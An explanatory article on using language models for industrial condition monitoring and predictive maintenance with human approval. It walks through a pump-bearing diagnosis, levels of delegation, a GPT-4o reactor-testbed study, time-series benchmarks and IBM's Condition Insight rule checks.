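# Language models in industrial monitoring and predictive maintenance, with people making the final decision

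## How machines are monitored and where a language model fits

Condition monitoring means judging a machine's health from measurements taken while it runs, such as temperature, vibration, pressure or electric current. Factories, power plants and utilities have done this for decades, and for much of that time they have used statistics and machine learning to interpret the measurements. Since about 2023, engineers have also been trying large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and respond to requests in ordinary language. The model takes in sensor data, maintenance records and manuals, and produces an explanation of what may be wrong and advice on what to do about it for an engineer or technician. A person makes the final decision and must review or approve any action before it is taken on the machine. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop.

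### One pump, from reading to repair

In this example, which uses invented but realistic figures, one pump circulates cooling water around a factory and a second is on standby. A sensor on the first pump's bearing housing measures how fast the metal shakes, normally about 2.5 millimetres per second. The plant's engineers have set an alarm threshold at 4.5. One night the reading crosses it, and an alarm appears on the SCADA screen in the control room. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software operators use to monitor and control a plant. Along with the sensors and controllers, it is part of the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

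The alarm carries very little information. A worn bearing would set it off, and so would an unbalanced impeller, a shaft out of line with its motor, or a loose sensor. So in the morning an engineer splits the vibration into its frequencies. Suppose the shaft turns 25 times a second. An unbalanced impeller shakes the pump at that same rate. A crack in the fixed outer ring of a bearing produces a knock each time a ball rolls over it, and the number of knocks per second is roughly

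(number of balls ÷ 2) × shaft speed × (1 − d/D),

where d is the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle on which the balls run. With eight balls and d/D of 0.2, that gives 4 × 25 × 0.8, or 80 knocks a second. A peak at 80 therefore points to the bearing.

The engineer looks for supporting evidence in written documents. The plant may have a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table in which engineers list how each part can fail, why, and with what effects. The computerized maintenance management system (CMMS), a database of equipment, inspections and past jobs, may hold a note from the spring: "brg noisy, greased, ok". The manufacturer's manual gives the bearing type and the permitted misalignment.

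If the evidence supports the diagnosis, the engineer raises a work order, which is the formal instruction to inspect or repair a machine and later the record of what the technician did. A planner checks that a bearing is in stock and picks a day when the standby pump can take over. The technician isolates and opens the pump, perhaps finds that misalignment ruined the bearing, and corrects both faults. The technician then types a line or two into the work order, and these notes are often the only evidence of whether the diagnosis was right.

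### When to repair, and what older software does

A company can wait for a machine to break, which is often the cheapest policy for a small fan. With repair by calendar, it replaces the pump's bearing every two years, say, whatever its condition. This discards many sound bearings and does not prevent a failure after eight months. With repair by condition, the company acts when a measurement crosses a limit, as in the example. With repair by prediction, it uses the trend to forecast later measurements. If the vibration rose from 2.5 to 4.5 in forty days, a straight line would reach 9 in another ninety. Bearing damage tends to speed up, so ninety days is probably too long an estimate, and much of the skill is in fitting a better curve. Predictive maintenance is the general name for scheduling repairs from signs of approaching failure, and in practice people use the term for simple limits as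 well as forecasts.

Software has long helped people monitor machines. *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* (Di Maggio, 2025) reviews the established methods. Anomaly detectors learn what normal readings look like and flag departures from them. Fault classifiers, often neural networks trained on labelled vibration recordings, identify the type of fault. Other programs estimate remaining useful life, the hours or cycles left before failure. These methods have well-known weaknesses. Failures are rare, so there are few training examples, and a program that works on one machine may do badly on another.

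Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, measured how hard that second problem is using agents, which are language models that work in steps and can call tools such as databases, forecasting programs or code. Each agent received data from some machines and had two hours to write a predictor, which the researchers then tested on machines or operating conditions they had withheld. The 24 public datasets covered equipment including bearings, engines, batteries and wind turbines. A score of 100 meant no error, and 50 meant half the error of a simple baseline. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 43. Automated machine-learning software scored less than half that. On the four datasets where the researchers rebuilt published methods, only 6 of 30 implementations beat the agent's own design.

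A language model can now build the older kind of tool, often better than those in the literature. It writes a program that then monitors the pump without the model. This approach is not yet dependable, since nearly one in ten of the best agent's runs produced a predictor worse than the baseline. Two models small enough to run on a plant's own hardware scored only 14.3 and 16.5, which matters to any company that does not let its data leave the site.

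### The work left to people

Even a good predictor outputs only a number or a label. On the night of the pump alarm, the control room may also have received a low-flow alarm, a high motor current and a rising temperature further down the line. Someone has to work out that these all come from one fault. Someone also has to know that "brg" means bearing, that the pump has different names in SCADA and the CMMS, and which page of the manual applies.

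Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, describe the same problem in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, where a building may record thousands of measurements under cryptic, vendor-specific names. They see the language model chiefly as a layer that connects this fragmented data, and they leave fast control and short-range forecasting to conventional methods. Aghaei and Ansari (2026), in *Foundation language models through the lens of manufacturing*, similarly assign sensor-based anomaly detection to traditional AI. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested make this division less clear for the task of developing predictive models, but it holds up better for reading manuals.

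Language models are mostly connected to plant documents and data through two techniques. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first fetches relevant documents, such as the pump manual and earlier work orders, and the model answers from them. An agent also decides which database to query or which calculation to run next. Di Maggio sketches an agent that would fill in a work order with the signals, fault codes, suggested action and a priority, then wait for a person to confirm it. Di Maggio also lists what could go wrong, including large numbers of unnecessary or duplicate orders.

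The basic risk is hallucination, when a model makes a plausible statement that its evidence does not support. It can be hard to notice when the answer is otherwise correct. Neubauer and colleagues discuss a version of GPT-3.5 whose accuracy at naming air-handling faults rose from 29.5% to nearly 100% on a standard benchmark after extra training. Other types of equipment needed separate training, and the model could name the right fault but give the wrong cause. For the pump, that mistake is expensive, because a technician who replaces the bearing but leaves the shaft misaligned will have to return to repair it within months.

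### Five degrees of delegation

How much such a mistake costs depends on what the company lets the model do.

| Degree | What the model does about the pump | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Gathers the vibration trend, the alarms and the past work orders | Diagnoses the fault and decides |
| Recommends | Names a worn bearing as the likely cause and suggests replacing it | Weighs the advice and writes any work order |
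| Drafts for approval | Fills in the work order | Approves, edits or rejects it |
| Acts unless vetoed | Issues the work order after four hours if nobody objects | Has four hours to stop it |
| Acts alone | Issues the work order | Learns of it afterwards, if at all |

The scheme condenses an older one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. For decisions, they drew on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale from 1978. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth, the person has a limited time to veto it. From the seventh step upward, the computer acts by itself, and the steps differ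 in how much it reports afterwards.

Treating the functions separately is useful in a plant because an agent may fetch records without human help but only be allowed to recommend repairs. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An engineer who approves drafts all day does a different job from one who diagnoses pumps, and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it or to miss problems it didn't flag.

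Later researchers doubt how much such scales can predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to a fellow human-factors researcher, agreed that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The five degrees are safest as a record of who makes the decision, and experiments are needed to show whether that person decides well.

Commercial software already offers similar settings. *Set Human Oversight*, a documentation page from the industrial data software vendor HiveMQ, describes three "lanes" for agents. In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without approval, and in the controlled lane, it acts only after a person explicitly agrees. In the supervised lane, it waits a set period for a reply, then applies the timeout action the customer selected if none comes. If that action is to proceed, not replying has the same effect as approving, so the plant has human oversight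 only while someone is reading the messages.

### Maintenance advice, process control and safety systems

The degrees don't measure what is at stake, so the distinction between maintenance advice and process control also matters. "Replace the bearing next week" is maintenance advice. It goes through a planner and a technician, and there is usually time to question it. "Slow the pump by a tenth" is process control. It changes what the plant is doing now, and a wrong command takes effect before anyone has had time to check it.

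A safety system is separate from both. On the example pump, it might be a second vibration sensor wired to a simple relay that cuts the motor at 9 millimetres per second, regardless of what SCADA or a language model outputs. This is part of functional safety, which protects people and property from physical harm caused by malfunctioning equipment. The safety system's value comes from sharing as little as possible with the systems it guards against. Neubauer and colleagues therefore want hard-coded limits outside the language model, along with a fallback controller or manual override that works when the model is unavailable. Government security agencies have also issued guidance on where in a plant a language model may be used.

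Language models have controlled some equipment in real use. In one trial covered by Neubauer and colleagues, a model chose temperature settings in a working office for about seven and a half weeks, and the researchers reported energy savings of 47.9% when it worked without additional help. The stakes were low, since a bad setting would leave people cold. None of the 66 studies in the review gave a model unsupervised control of safety-critical equipment.

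Maintenance software can still cross the boundary by changing alarm thresholds. HiveMQ lists threshold adjustments among the reversible actions suited to its supervised lane. An engineer can quickly lower the pump's alarm threshold from 6 back to 4.5, but can't recover the warning the plant missed while the threshold was higher.

### How common each use is

Most published work is at the lower degrees. For *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) searched the literature in September 2025 and analysed 88 publications, each of which could have several purposes. Assisting a user was a purpose in 71 of them, monitoring in 36, diagnosis and fault management in 24, and control in 23. An earlier review of conventional industrial agents, which they used for comparison, recorded no user assistance.

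Repair gets less attention than monitoring. In *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim sorted about 75 applications by use and found 21 in monitoring and control and 8 in repair and maintenance. Few of the 8 were validated field studies. The figure of 21 slightly overstates the work on monitoring, because a third of those applications concern robots, including robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and have little to do with machine health.

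Very few of these systems have left the laboratory. Henkel and colleagues classed 75.0% of the publications they reviewed as laboratory validation and demonstration, and 9.1%, or eight publications, as deployment. Their deployment category includes prototypes tested in real operation, so the eight may not all be in daily use. Aghaei and Ansari, who reviewed 84 manufacturing studies, also report that most prototypes have not reached a real plant and that researchers publish unreliable results less often than successes.

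The lack of sustained operation is clearest in the heating and cooling literature. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found four pilots in real buildings, two of which describe the same office trial, and no sustained operation. They judged three studies close to ready for industry to adopt and none ready now. Nine of the 66 deal mainly with finding and diagnosing faults, the nearest equivalent to the pump. None of those nine ran live. Six used historical data, two took place in a laboratory or with test users, and one was a simulation.

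These counts probably understate what companies are doing. Henkel and colleagues note that firms have reasons to keep working systems confidential and little incentive to publish once a prototype is finished. Journals are also slow to publish. The heating and cooling review covers papers up to March 2026, but the most common models in it are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, several generations behind those that Chen and colleagues tested that autumn. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but field trials would still be missing. Companies that do report results often use business measures. Di Maggio cites an oil and gas report of a 20% rise in operational productivity after engineers began using a language model to search manuals and past incidents, but this figure doesn't show how often the model's advice was correct.

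## A language model that reads live measurements from a reactor testbed

An engineer investigating an alarm has to collect the readings and work out what they mean together. Researchers at Texas A&M University tried giving that job to a language model (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*). They connected OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, to a laboratory rig that imitates the cooling system of a small modular reactor, a nuclear reactor compact enough to build largely in a factory. The model received live measurements and a simulation's predictions, then wrote an assessment for the operator, who decided what to do.

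### The rig and its digital twin

The rig uses four electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Together they supply up to 15.7 kilowatts to the water in one loop of pipe. Heat exchangers pass the heat to a second loop and then to a third, which carries it away. Above the heaters, a motor raises and lowers a dummy control rod. A real control rod absorbs neutrons, so pushing it in slows the chain reaction. The rig has no neutrons, and its heaters and rod have separate control signals, so the rod can affect the heat only through the software.

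A digital twin is a computer model that uses data from a particular physical system to predict how that system will behave. This one is based on the System Analysis Module, a reactor simulation code. The code divides the three loops into 127 small volumes of fluid and calculates how heat and water move between them. It also estimates 247 quantities that no sensor measures, such as pipe wall temperatures. When the researchers raised the power in steps to 9.2 kilowatts, the simulated temperature at the first loop's outlet was off by 0.67 °C on average.

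To get predictions faster, Lim and colleagues trained a small neural network on about an hour of measurements from the rig. It takes the last 30 seconds of data and predicts the next 10. When run repeatedly to predict further ahead, it covered nearly six minutes of simulated time in 0.57 seconds.

The faster predictions were somewhat less accurate. The researchers asked the system to predict the rig's state after a jump from idle to 1,889 watts of electricity. The rig generates no electricity, so the software estimates the output by assuming that a power plant would convert 45% of the heat reaching the third loop. The predicted temperatures were off by 3.15 °C on average, and the predicted electrical output was 42% too low. Most of the temperature errors were on the low side, which makes the danger of overheating look smaller than it is, although Lim and colleagues describe this as a conservative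 bias that adds to the safety margin. The error did no harm here because the heaters were about 110 °C below their limit.

### From sensor to prompt

A programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs the rig's equipment, samples the sensors ten times a second. It shares the readings through OPC UA, a standard protocol for exchanging data between industrial devices. When an operator types a question, a program collects the latest values, adds the twin's predictions and labels each number, so that 26.36 is identified as the water temperature at the test section's inlet. A standing instruction gives GPT-4o background on the rig and its temperature limits, which are 80 °C for the water loops and 200 °C for the heaters. The model then writes an answer, which appears on the operator's dashboard.

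The model had no tools, so unlike the agents in the AssetOpsBench benchmark, it could not look up yesterday's readings or run a calculation. The message included only one value from each sensor, so it didn't show whether a temperature was rising or falling. The researchers' diagram includes a route for sending commands back to the rig, but in the reported example the model only produced text, and the controller kept control of the safety interlocks.

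### The reported example

While the rig was idle, the operator asked the model to analyze the rig's current state, forecast what would happen if demand rose to 1.89 kilowatts, and identify any safety concerns. Lim and colleagues count 31 measurements in the model's input, but the message they print lists 27. A selection of these measurements shows how the model handled them in its reply.

| Quantity | Measured now | Twin's forecast after the increase | GPT-4o's comment |
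|---|---|---|---|
| Heater power | 0.00 kW | 5.33 kW | Significantly lower than expected |
| Control rod insertion | 100% | 65.91% | Fully inserted, wrong for the desired power |
| First loop, water leaving the heaters | 26.39 °C | 37.71 °C | Significantly lower than expected |
| Heaters | 26.65 °C | About 90 °C | Not operating at the required power |
| Third loop, outlet | 26.38 °C | 32.05 °C | Close to expected |
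| First loop, flow | 0.1269 kg/s | 0.1275 kg/s | Close to expected |

The message also gave a heater voltage of 35.78 V and a current of 0.72 A. According to the researchers, the model identified the fully inserted control rod, not equipment failure, as the reason power was zero despite these readings. They also say it advised the operator to move the rod in 5% steps, hold for 30 seconds after each, and pause at 80%.

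The printed reply contains much less. It notes the zero power and the inserted rod one after the other, never mentions the voltage or the current, and doesn't rule out a malfunction. Its only advice on moving the rod is to adjust it gradually. The detailed steps may come from another run, but the printed exchange doesn't support them.

The diagnosis is probably right, at least in that the rig was idle and healthy. The voltage times the current is 26 watts, under 0.2% of the heaters' maximum. The current sensor measures up to 100 A with a stated uncertainty of 0.5%. If that percentage applies to the full range, the uncertainty is half an amp, and most of the 0.72 A could be measurement error.

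No heat is expected when the rod is inserted, but a broken heater controller would have produced the same readings. To test whether the model can distinguish these cases, the researchers could have changed the rod position in the message to 66%, left the power at zero, and checked whether the model suspected a fault.

Other parts of the reply are wrong. The twin's figures describe the rig after the power increase, but the model treated them as what the rig should already have shown. It therefore reported "insufficient heat generation" and poor heat transfer between the loops, although the system was switched off. At a working plant, that mistake could lead a technician to open a heat exchanger that was working properly. The model also judged the third loop normal, although its outlet temperature was 5.7 °C below the twin's figure, after calling the first loop abnormal with an inlet temperature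 only 3.0 °C below.

Its conclusion, that the rig could safely meet the demand, doesn't follow from the numbers either. The heat that water carries away is

heat (kW) = flow (kg/s) × 4.18 × temperature rise (°C),

where 4.18 is the energy in kilojoules needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. For the third loop, the twin forecast a flow of 0.1018 kg/s and a rise of 5.8 °C, which gives about 2.5 kilowatts. Converting 45% of that yields 1.1 kilowatts of electricity, well short of the 1.89 the operator wanted. An engineer who knew the conversion rate could have noticed this from the message alone.

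This forecast was 42% too low, and the rig could deliver the power. The model's conclusion was therefore correct even though its own evidence contradicted it, and an operator who judged the model by the outcome would have seen a success.

### How many correct answers it takes

The example shows that the connection works, since readings reached the model with the right labels and the model quoted them accurately. One exchange isn't enough to establish an error rate, though. Lim and colleagues also report that the model flagged the impossible readings they inserted, such as negative flow, but they don't give the number of attempts or misses.

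A simple calculation shows how much testing a low error rate would need. Suppose the model answers n independent questions and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in what statisticians call the rule of three appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Thirty correct answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. To support a claim of "below 1%", the model needs about 300 correct answers in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. A single mistake raises the requirement to roughly 470 answers. The approximation fails for one correct answer, where the exact bound rules out only error rates above 95%.

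The rule assumes that the questions are independent and resemble those the model will get in use. Three hundred questions about the same idle rig would provide little more evidence than one. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) shows how misleading a narrow test can be. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions about which sensor reveals which fault. It answered 88.0% of 534 new questions correctly, but only 43.1% after the researchers altered them, for example by rewording them and shuffling the answers.

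Real faults are too rare to supply 300 varied cases quickly, but the digital twin could help. At 0.57 seconds a run, it could simulate 300 operating conditions in about three minutes, and the researchers could insert faults into the results. An engineer would still have to grade 300 replies, which would be most of the work. The simulated cases would also reflect the twin's errors, so the test set would need some recorded faults from real equipment.

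### Numbers as text, plots as images

A snapshot is enough to compare readings with limits, but evidence of wear is usually in the history of readings. The rig's 16 temperature sensors each take ten readings a second, producing 576,000 numbers an hour, and writing them all into a prompt is impractical. In tests for *KairosVL* (2026), a model for interpreting time series, even a few hours of data at two readings a minute used a prohibitive number of tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text. Commercial models also copied out long stretches of the data while reasoning, and their accuracy fell. A large, detailed plot used only about 1,500 tokens and led to better answers in every scenario tested.

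Some faults also have a recognisable shape when plotted. A control valve with too much static friction sticks while the controller's signal builds up, then jumps, which engineers call stiction. When the valve's position is plotted against the signal, a healthy valve traces a fairly smooth line, while a sticking valve traces flat stretches and sudden steps. Xue, Shang, Huang and Huang published StictionGPT in 2025. According to Damarla and Zhu, it converts data from the control loop into diagnostic images, and a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, checks them for stiction. The programmer does part of the diagnosis by choosing what to plot, so the model has a narrower task than GPT-4o had on the reactor rig.

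Whether plots are better in general is less clear. Two studies gave OpenAI's models the same questions with the data shown as plots and as numbers. *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,125 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. *Twice Upon a Time* (Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) uses TSExam, an older set of 746 questions about patterns, noise and anomalies in artificial data.

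| Test | Model | Numbers as text | Plots | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSExam, all questions | GPT-4o | 58.6% | 73.6% | not reported |
| TSExam, all questions | GPT-5 | 72.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| TSExam, anomalies | GPT-5 | 70.4% | 64.8% | 73.1% |
| TSRBench, all questions | GPT-5 | 55.5% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| TSRBench, anomalies | GPT-5 | 61.2% | 69.8% | 61.2% |
| TSRBench, calculations | GPT-5 | 72.2% | 64.0% | 72.0% |

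GPT-4o, the model used on the reactor testbed, did much better with plots on TSExam. The gap is smaller for GPT-5, and it reverses on TSRBench. The anomaly results, which matter most for maintenance, conflict between the two tests. Each test seems to include little more than a hundred anomaly questions, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

Text has a more consistent advantage for reading exact values. On a third test, Zisling and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the size of trends when it received numbers and 61.3% when it received plots. It did better with plots on brief events such as spikes, scoring 41.4% compared with 25.6% for numbers. Text was therefore a reasonable choice for the rig's snapshot, but a plot would probably work better for a month of pump vibration data.

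Giving the models both text and plots added little on TSRBench. Yu and colleagues found that the models solved different questions with text than with plots, so a model that always used the better form would have scored far higher. Given both, the models mostly solved questions they could already solve with one. Raising the reasoning effort helped more, taking GPT-5-mini from 46.9% to 54.1% when it had both forms. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting on TSRBench and a medium one on TSExam, and neither test includes the GPT-6 models of autumn 2026, so current systems probably do better than the scores in the table.

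Special training can also bring a small model up to this level. Zisling and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from late 2025, to read a second picture alongside the ordinary plot. Their software cuts the measurements into overlapping stretches and stacks them side by side, so that a regular cycle appears as parallel stripes. The trained model scored 53.2% on TSRBench, about the same as GPT-5, and 89.9% on TSExam. Some of its training material came from a version of the program that generates TSExam's questions, which inflates the TSExam score. The second picture helped mostly with predicting events. On anomalies, the model scored 78.3%, only slightly above the 77.5% for a model trained on plots alone.

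### Whether the answer depends on the data

A model can also answer correctly without using the measurements, by guessing from the wording of the question. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) checked four specialised systems for this by altering or deleting the data and repeating the questions. Some of their questions come from industrial collections such as *FactoryBench* (2026), which is built on telemetry from industrial machines. Another collection, *SenTSR-Bench* (2026), pairs 110 recordings from real industrial sensors with questions about what happened, how it happened and what might fix it.

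ChatTS, one of the four systems, identified patterns correctly 59.9% of the time with the measurements and 59.2% without them. Deleting the measurements changed 30.5% of its answers, so it had not ignored them, but nearly as many answers became right as became wrong. No system answered more than 34% of the questions about causes correctly, and ChatTS did slightly better on these without the measurements.

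Anomaly detection depended more on the measurements. The best system reached 70.9% with them. Without them, each system gave the same answer to every question, and three always answered "normal", which would miss every fault in a plant. When Chen, Ni and colleagues scrambled the order of the readings, ChatTS improved from 62.5% to 68.9%. It may have relied on the spread of the values and made little use of their timing. The written explanations were also unreliable, since they often described features that were not in the data.

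These systems are much smaller than GPT-5, and their scores don't apply to it, but the same method can be used on GPT-5 with little effort. On the reactor testbed, a researcher could swap in the readings from another day and check whether the diagnosis changes with them.

Part of the work doesn't need a language model. *Enhancing LLM inference with human expert knowledge* (Ren, Deichsel and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with a fixed-rule program, using data from a group of robots. The program did best on questions about whether readings had crossed a threshold, while the language model gave better diagnoses once it had relevant expert knowledge. IBM's Condition Insight divides the work in a similar way, computing summaries before the model receives any input. When Yu and colleagues added ready-made statistics to GPT-5's input, its overall score rose by only 0.6 points, but its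 score on questions that required applying a stated rule rose by 14 points.

Much of GPT-4o's safety advice on the reactor rig consisted of rules to keep the water below 80 °C and the heaters below 200 °C. A few lines of code could check both limits ten times a second, without an operator having to ask.

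## IBM's Condition Insight and its fixed-rule checks

Condition Insight, a feature of IBM's maintenance management software Maximo, leaves much more of the work to ordinary code than the reactor testbed did. IBM released the component that supports it on 24 December 2025. Code first reduces a machine's records to a structured summary called the evidence packet. A language model then writes findings and recommendations from the packet and gives the machine one of three verdicts: "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". A separate program uses fixed rules to reach its own verdict, and the system compares the two.

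*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of IBM's Condition Insight and its use on about 1,500 machines. Six of the seven authors work at IBM. On the five-degree scale of delegation, the system is at the level where it makes recommendations and a person decides whether to raise a work order.

### Building the evidence packet

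A company's records on one pump are usually hard to combine. Names don't match, repair notes are terse, and the records often don't show which reading belongs to which component. O'Donncha and colleagues considered the links between records too unreliable for a model to work with directly, so their code condenses each source and puts the results in a six-part packet. The right-hand column shows what the packet might contain for the cooling-water pump in the first section, with invented values.

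| Part of the packet | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine details | Age, manufacturer, site, priority, whether it is running | Nine years old, high priority, running |
| Work orders | Counts by type, with preventive and corrective jobs | Four inspections; one repair, "brg noisy, greased, ok" |
| Meters | Patterns and unusual events in the readings | Vibration jumped last month |
| Alerts | Alarms and triggered rules | One high-vibration alert |
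| Failure modes | Component, mechanism and suggested actions | Bearing, wear, inspect and replace |
| Health scores | Each score with its range and meaning | 62 out of 100 |

This stage is deterministic, meaning the same records always produce the same packet. An engineer can trace a finding back to the record behind it. But a mistake in the code will also recur consistently, and the model has no other source that could expose it.

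A "meter" in Maximo is any measurement that the maintenance system stores at intervals, such as running hours or a monthly temperature. Another system has often averaged or totalled the underlying signal before Maximo stores it. The packet could therefore show that the pump's overall vibration had risen, but not the peak at 80 knocks a second that pointed to the bearing. Condition Insight has to rely on old work orders and the FMEA to identify the bearing. IBM's product announcement also lists time-series data among the inputs, so the commercial version may use more data than the version in the paper.

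The researchers say the model receives no raw readings, but their outline of the packet includes a field named "meter_values". That may just be a misleading name for the summaries.

### Gauges and running totals

How the code summarises a meter depends on what its numbers mean. A gauge, such as a temperature or vibration reading, can go up or down. For each reading, the code calculates a z-score, the distance from the meter's average in standard deviations:

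z = (reading − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

Condition Insight flags a reading if its z-score exceeds a threshold in either direction. It also looks for abrupt changes from one reading to the next, and another test screens out small fluctuations. The paper gives no threshold values, but 3 is a common choice for z-scores.

Suppose the pump's last ten monthly vibration readings were 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5 millimetres per second. The mean is 2.7 and the standard deviation 0.636, so the last reading has a z-score of 1.8 ÷ 0.636, or 2.83. With a threshold of 3, the test does not flag it, although the reading has reached the plant's alarm level.

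The extreme reading inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, which makes it harder to detect. Shiffler proved that the largest z-score possible among n readings is (n − 1)/√n. For ten readings that is 2.85, so even a vibration of 450 would pass. Comparing the new reading with only the nine before it would give a z-score of about 28. The test for abrupt changes would probably also catch this jump, so the deployed code may well flag it.

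Slow wear is harder to detect this way. If the ten readings had climbed in equal steps from 2.5 to 4.5, the last would have a z-score of only 1.49, and no step would be larger than 0.23. No reading in an evenly rising series can have a z-score above about 1.73, however long the series is. O'Donncha and colleagues say the code also detects trends and drift, but they give formulas only for the simpler tests.

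Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. For normally distributed data, the chance of a z-score beyond 3 is about 1 in 370, according to the website Statistics By Jim. A company that takes five gauge readings a week on each of 1,500 machines would get about 20 false alarms a week from healthy equipment. With a threshold of 2, it would get about 340.

Running totals should only rise, so the code treats them differently. It subtracts the previous reading from each new one and checks these increments for three kinds of event.

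| Event | Test | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The increment is below zero | Someone replaced the meter or mistyped a reading |
| Unusual rate | The increment is outside the mean ± k standard deviations of all increments | The machine ran much more or less than usual |
| Flat period | Increments stay within a small tolerance of zero | The machine stood idle, or the meter failed |

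Suppose the pump's hour meter read 1,000, 1,160, 1,325, 1,490, 1,490, 1,490, 12 and 175 in successive weeks. The increments are 160, 165, 165, 0, 0, −1,478 and 163, so the code would report a flat period followed by a reset. The pump may have stood idle for two weeks before a technician happened to replace the meter. Or the meter may have broken while the pump kept running, and the technician replaced it for that reason. In the second case, the pump has about 330 more hours of wear than its record shows. The readings fit both explanations, and only a work order or a note on whether the pump was running could show which is correct.

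The reset can also spoil the test for unusual rates. If the code includes −1,478 when it calculates the normal band and sets k to 2, the band runs from about −1,330 to 1,090. The test would then accept 400 running hours in a week, although a week has only 168 hours. Removing resets before calculating the band avoids the problem, but the published formulas don't include that step.

### Matching old repairs to failure modes

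The code also links past repairs to the FMEA. It converts each work-order description and each failure mode into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Searching for the same words would miss many links, because a technician may write "brg noisy" where the engineers' table has "bearing wear". Embeddings usually come from a neural network, so even this repeatable stage probably depends on some machine learning.

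O'Donncha and colleagues match the whole collection of work orders to failure modes at once, rather than simply linking each order to the nearest one. They use a method called unbalanced optimal transport. The work orders can be pictured as piles of sand and the failure modes as holes. Moving sand further takes more effort, and the code looks for the plan that takes the least effort overall. In the ordinary version of the method, the plan has to clear every pile and fill every hole exactly. An order to repaint the guard rail would have to go into some failure mode, and faults the pump has never had would receive a share of its repairs. The unbalanced version can leave sand where it is and holes unfilled, but it penalises plans that do so. Another term in the calculation favours spreading the sand, so that a vague order such as "pump noisy" can count a little towards several failure modes.

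The matched failure modes limit the explanations the model may offer. This prevents some wild guesses, but it can also exclude the right answer if the engineers left it out of the table. IBM sells a failure library covering more than 800 types of equipment and 58,000 components that could fill such gaps. The paper doesn't identify the source of the tables used in the deployment.

It also doesn't report how often the matches were correct. Similar wording can lead to a wrong match. "Replaced bearing" is close in meaning to "bearing wear" and far from "shaft misalignment", even when misalignment ruined the bearing.

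### The model's instructions and the rule check

The model receives the packet and a long set of standing instructions. It must use only the evidence in the packet, group its findings by component and base its recommendations on the failure modes. It can list at most seven findings and seven recommendations. The instructions also give the criteria for the overall verdict, including open or delayed work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and unusual meter readings.

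A separate program applies those criteria as code. The exact rules are unpublished, but one rule might be that any unresolved alert means "Needs Attention". If the model then answered "Normal" for the pump, the program would catch the error without help from a person or another model.

The comparison works because a verdict has only three possible values. A finding such as "repeated bearing noise suggests poor lubrication" is free text, and it's unclear how fixed rules could check it. O'Donncha and colleagues report that the system revised or suppressed unsupported conclusions in use, but the only check they describe is the comparison of verdicts, where mismatches helped the developers find reasoning errors and improve the prompt. So the recommendation, which would send a technician to the pump, seems to have a weaker check than the verdict.

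The rules already produce a verdict, so the company doesn't strictly need one from the model, whose main contribution is the explanation. Asking the model for a verdict is still useful, because if it gets a simple label wrong, it has quite possibly misread other parts of the packet.

### Use at fourteen sites

IBM first offered Condition Insight to some customers as an early-access feature. In the researchers' published example, it summarised 200 days of work orders for a motor. The larger deployment covered about 1,500 machines in 16 equipment classes at 14 sites.

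A "substantial portion" of the machines received the verdict "Not Enough Data", though the paper gives no percentage. This is the right answer for a machine with few records, and a model limited to "healthy" or "faulty" can't give it. The verdict also depends on how well a company keeps its records. In *Maximo Condition Insight*, an article for companies preparing to use the feature, Carew describes common gaps. Staff may take meter readings only occasionally, some sites skip the failure codes, and the FMEA may be in a file outside Maximo. Duplicate entries can split one machine's history in two, which could make a failing pump look like two fairly healthy ones.

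The mix of verdicts was stable across the sites. O'Donncha and colleagues take this as a sign that the thresholds weren't tuned too closely to any one site. It could also mean that the rules respond weakly to real differences between sites, since a site with older, harder-worked equipment should have more machines in poor condition.

Practitioners sometimes overrode the system, mostly because they had local knowledge or knew about upcoming changes. An engineer might dismiss a warning about a pump due for replacement next month. The paper doesn't give the number of overrides or what happened to the machines afterwards. The reasons concern facts that were missing from the packet, so a better model would have missed them too. Reliabilityweb's *Introducing Maximo Application Suite 9.2* presents the feature as a way to depend less on individual expertise, but in these cases practitioners used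 their expertise to correct it.

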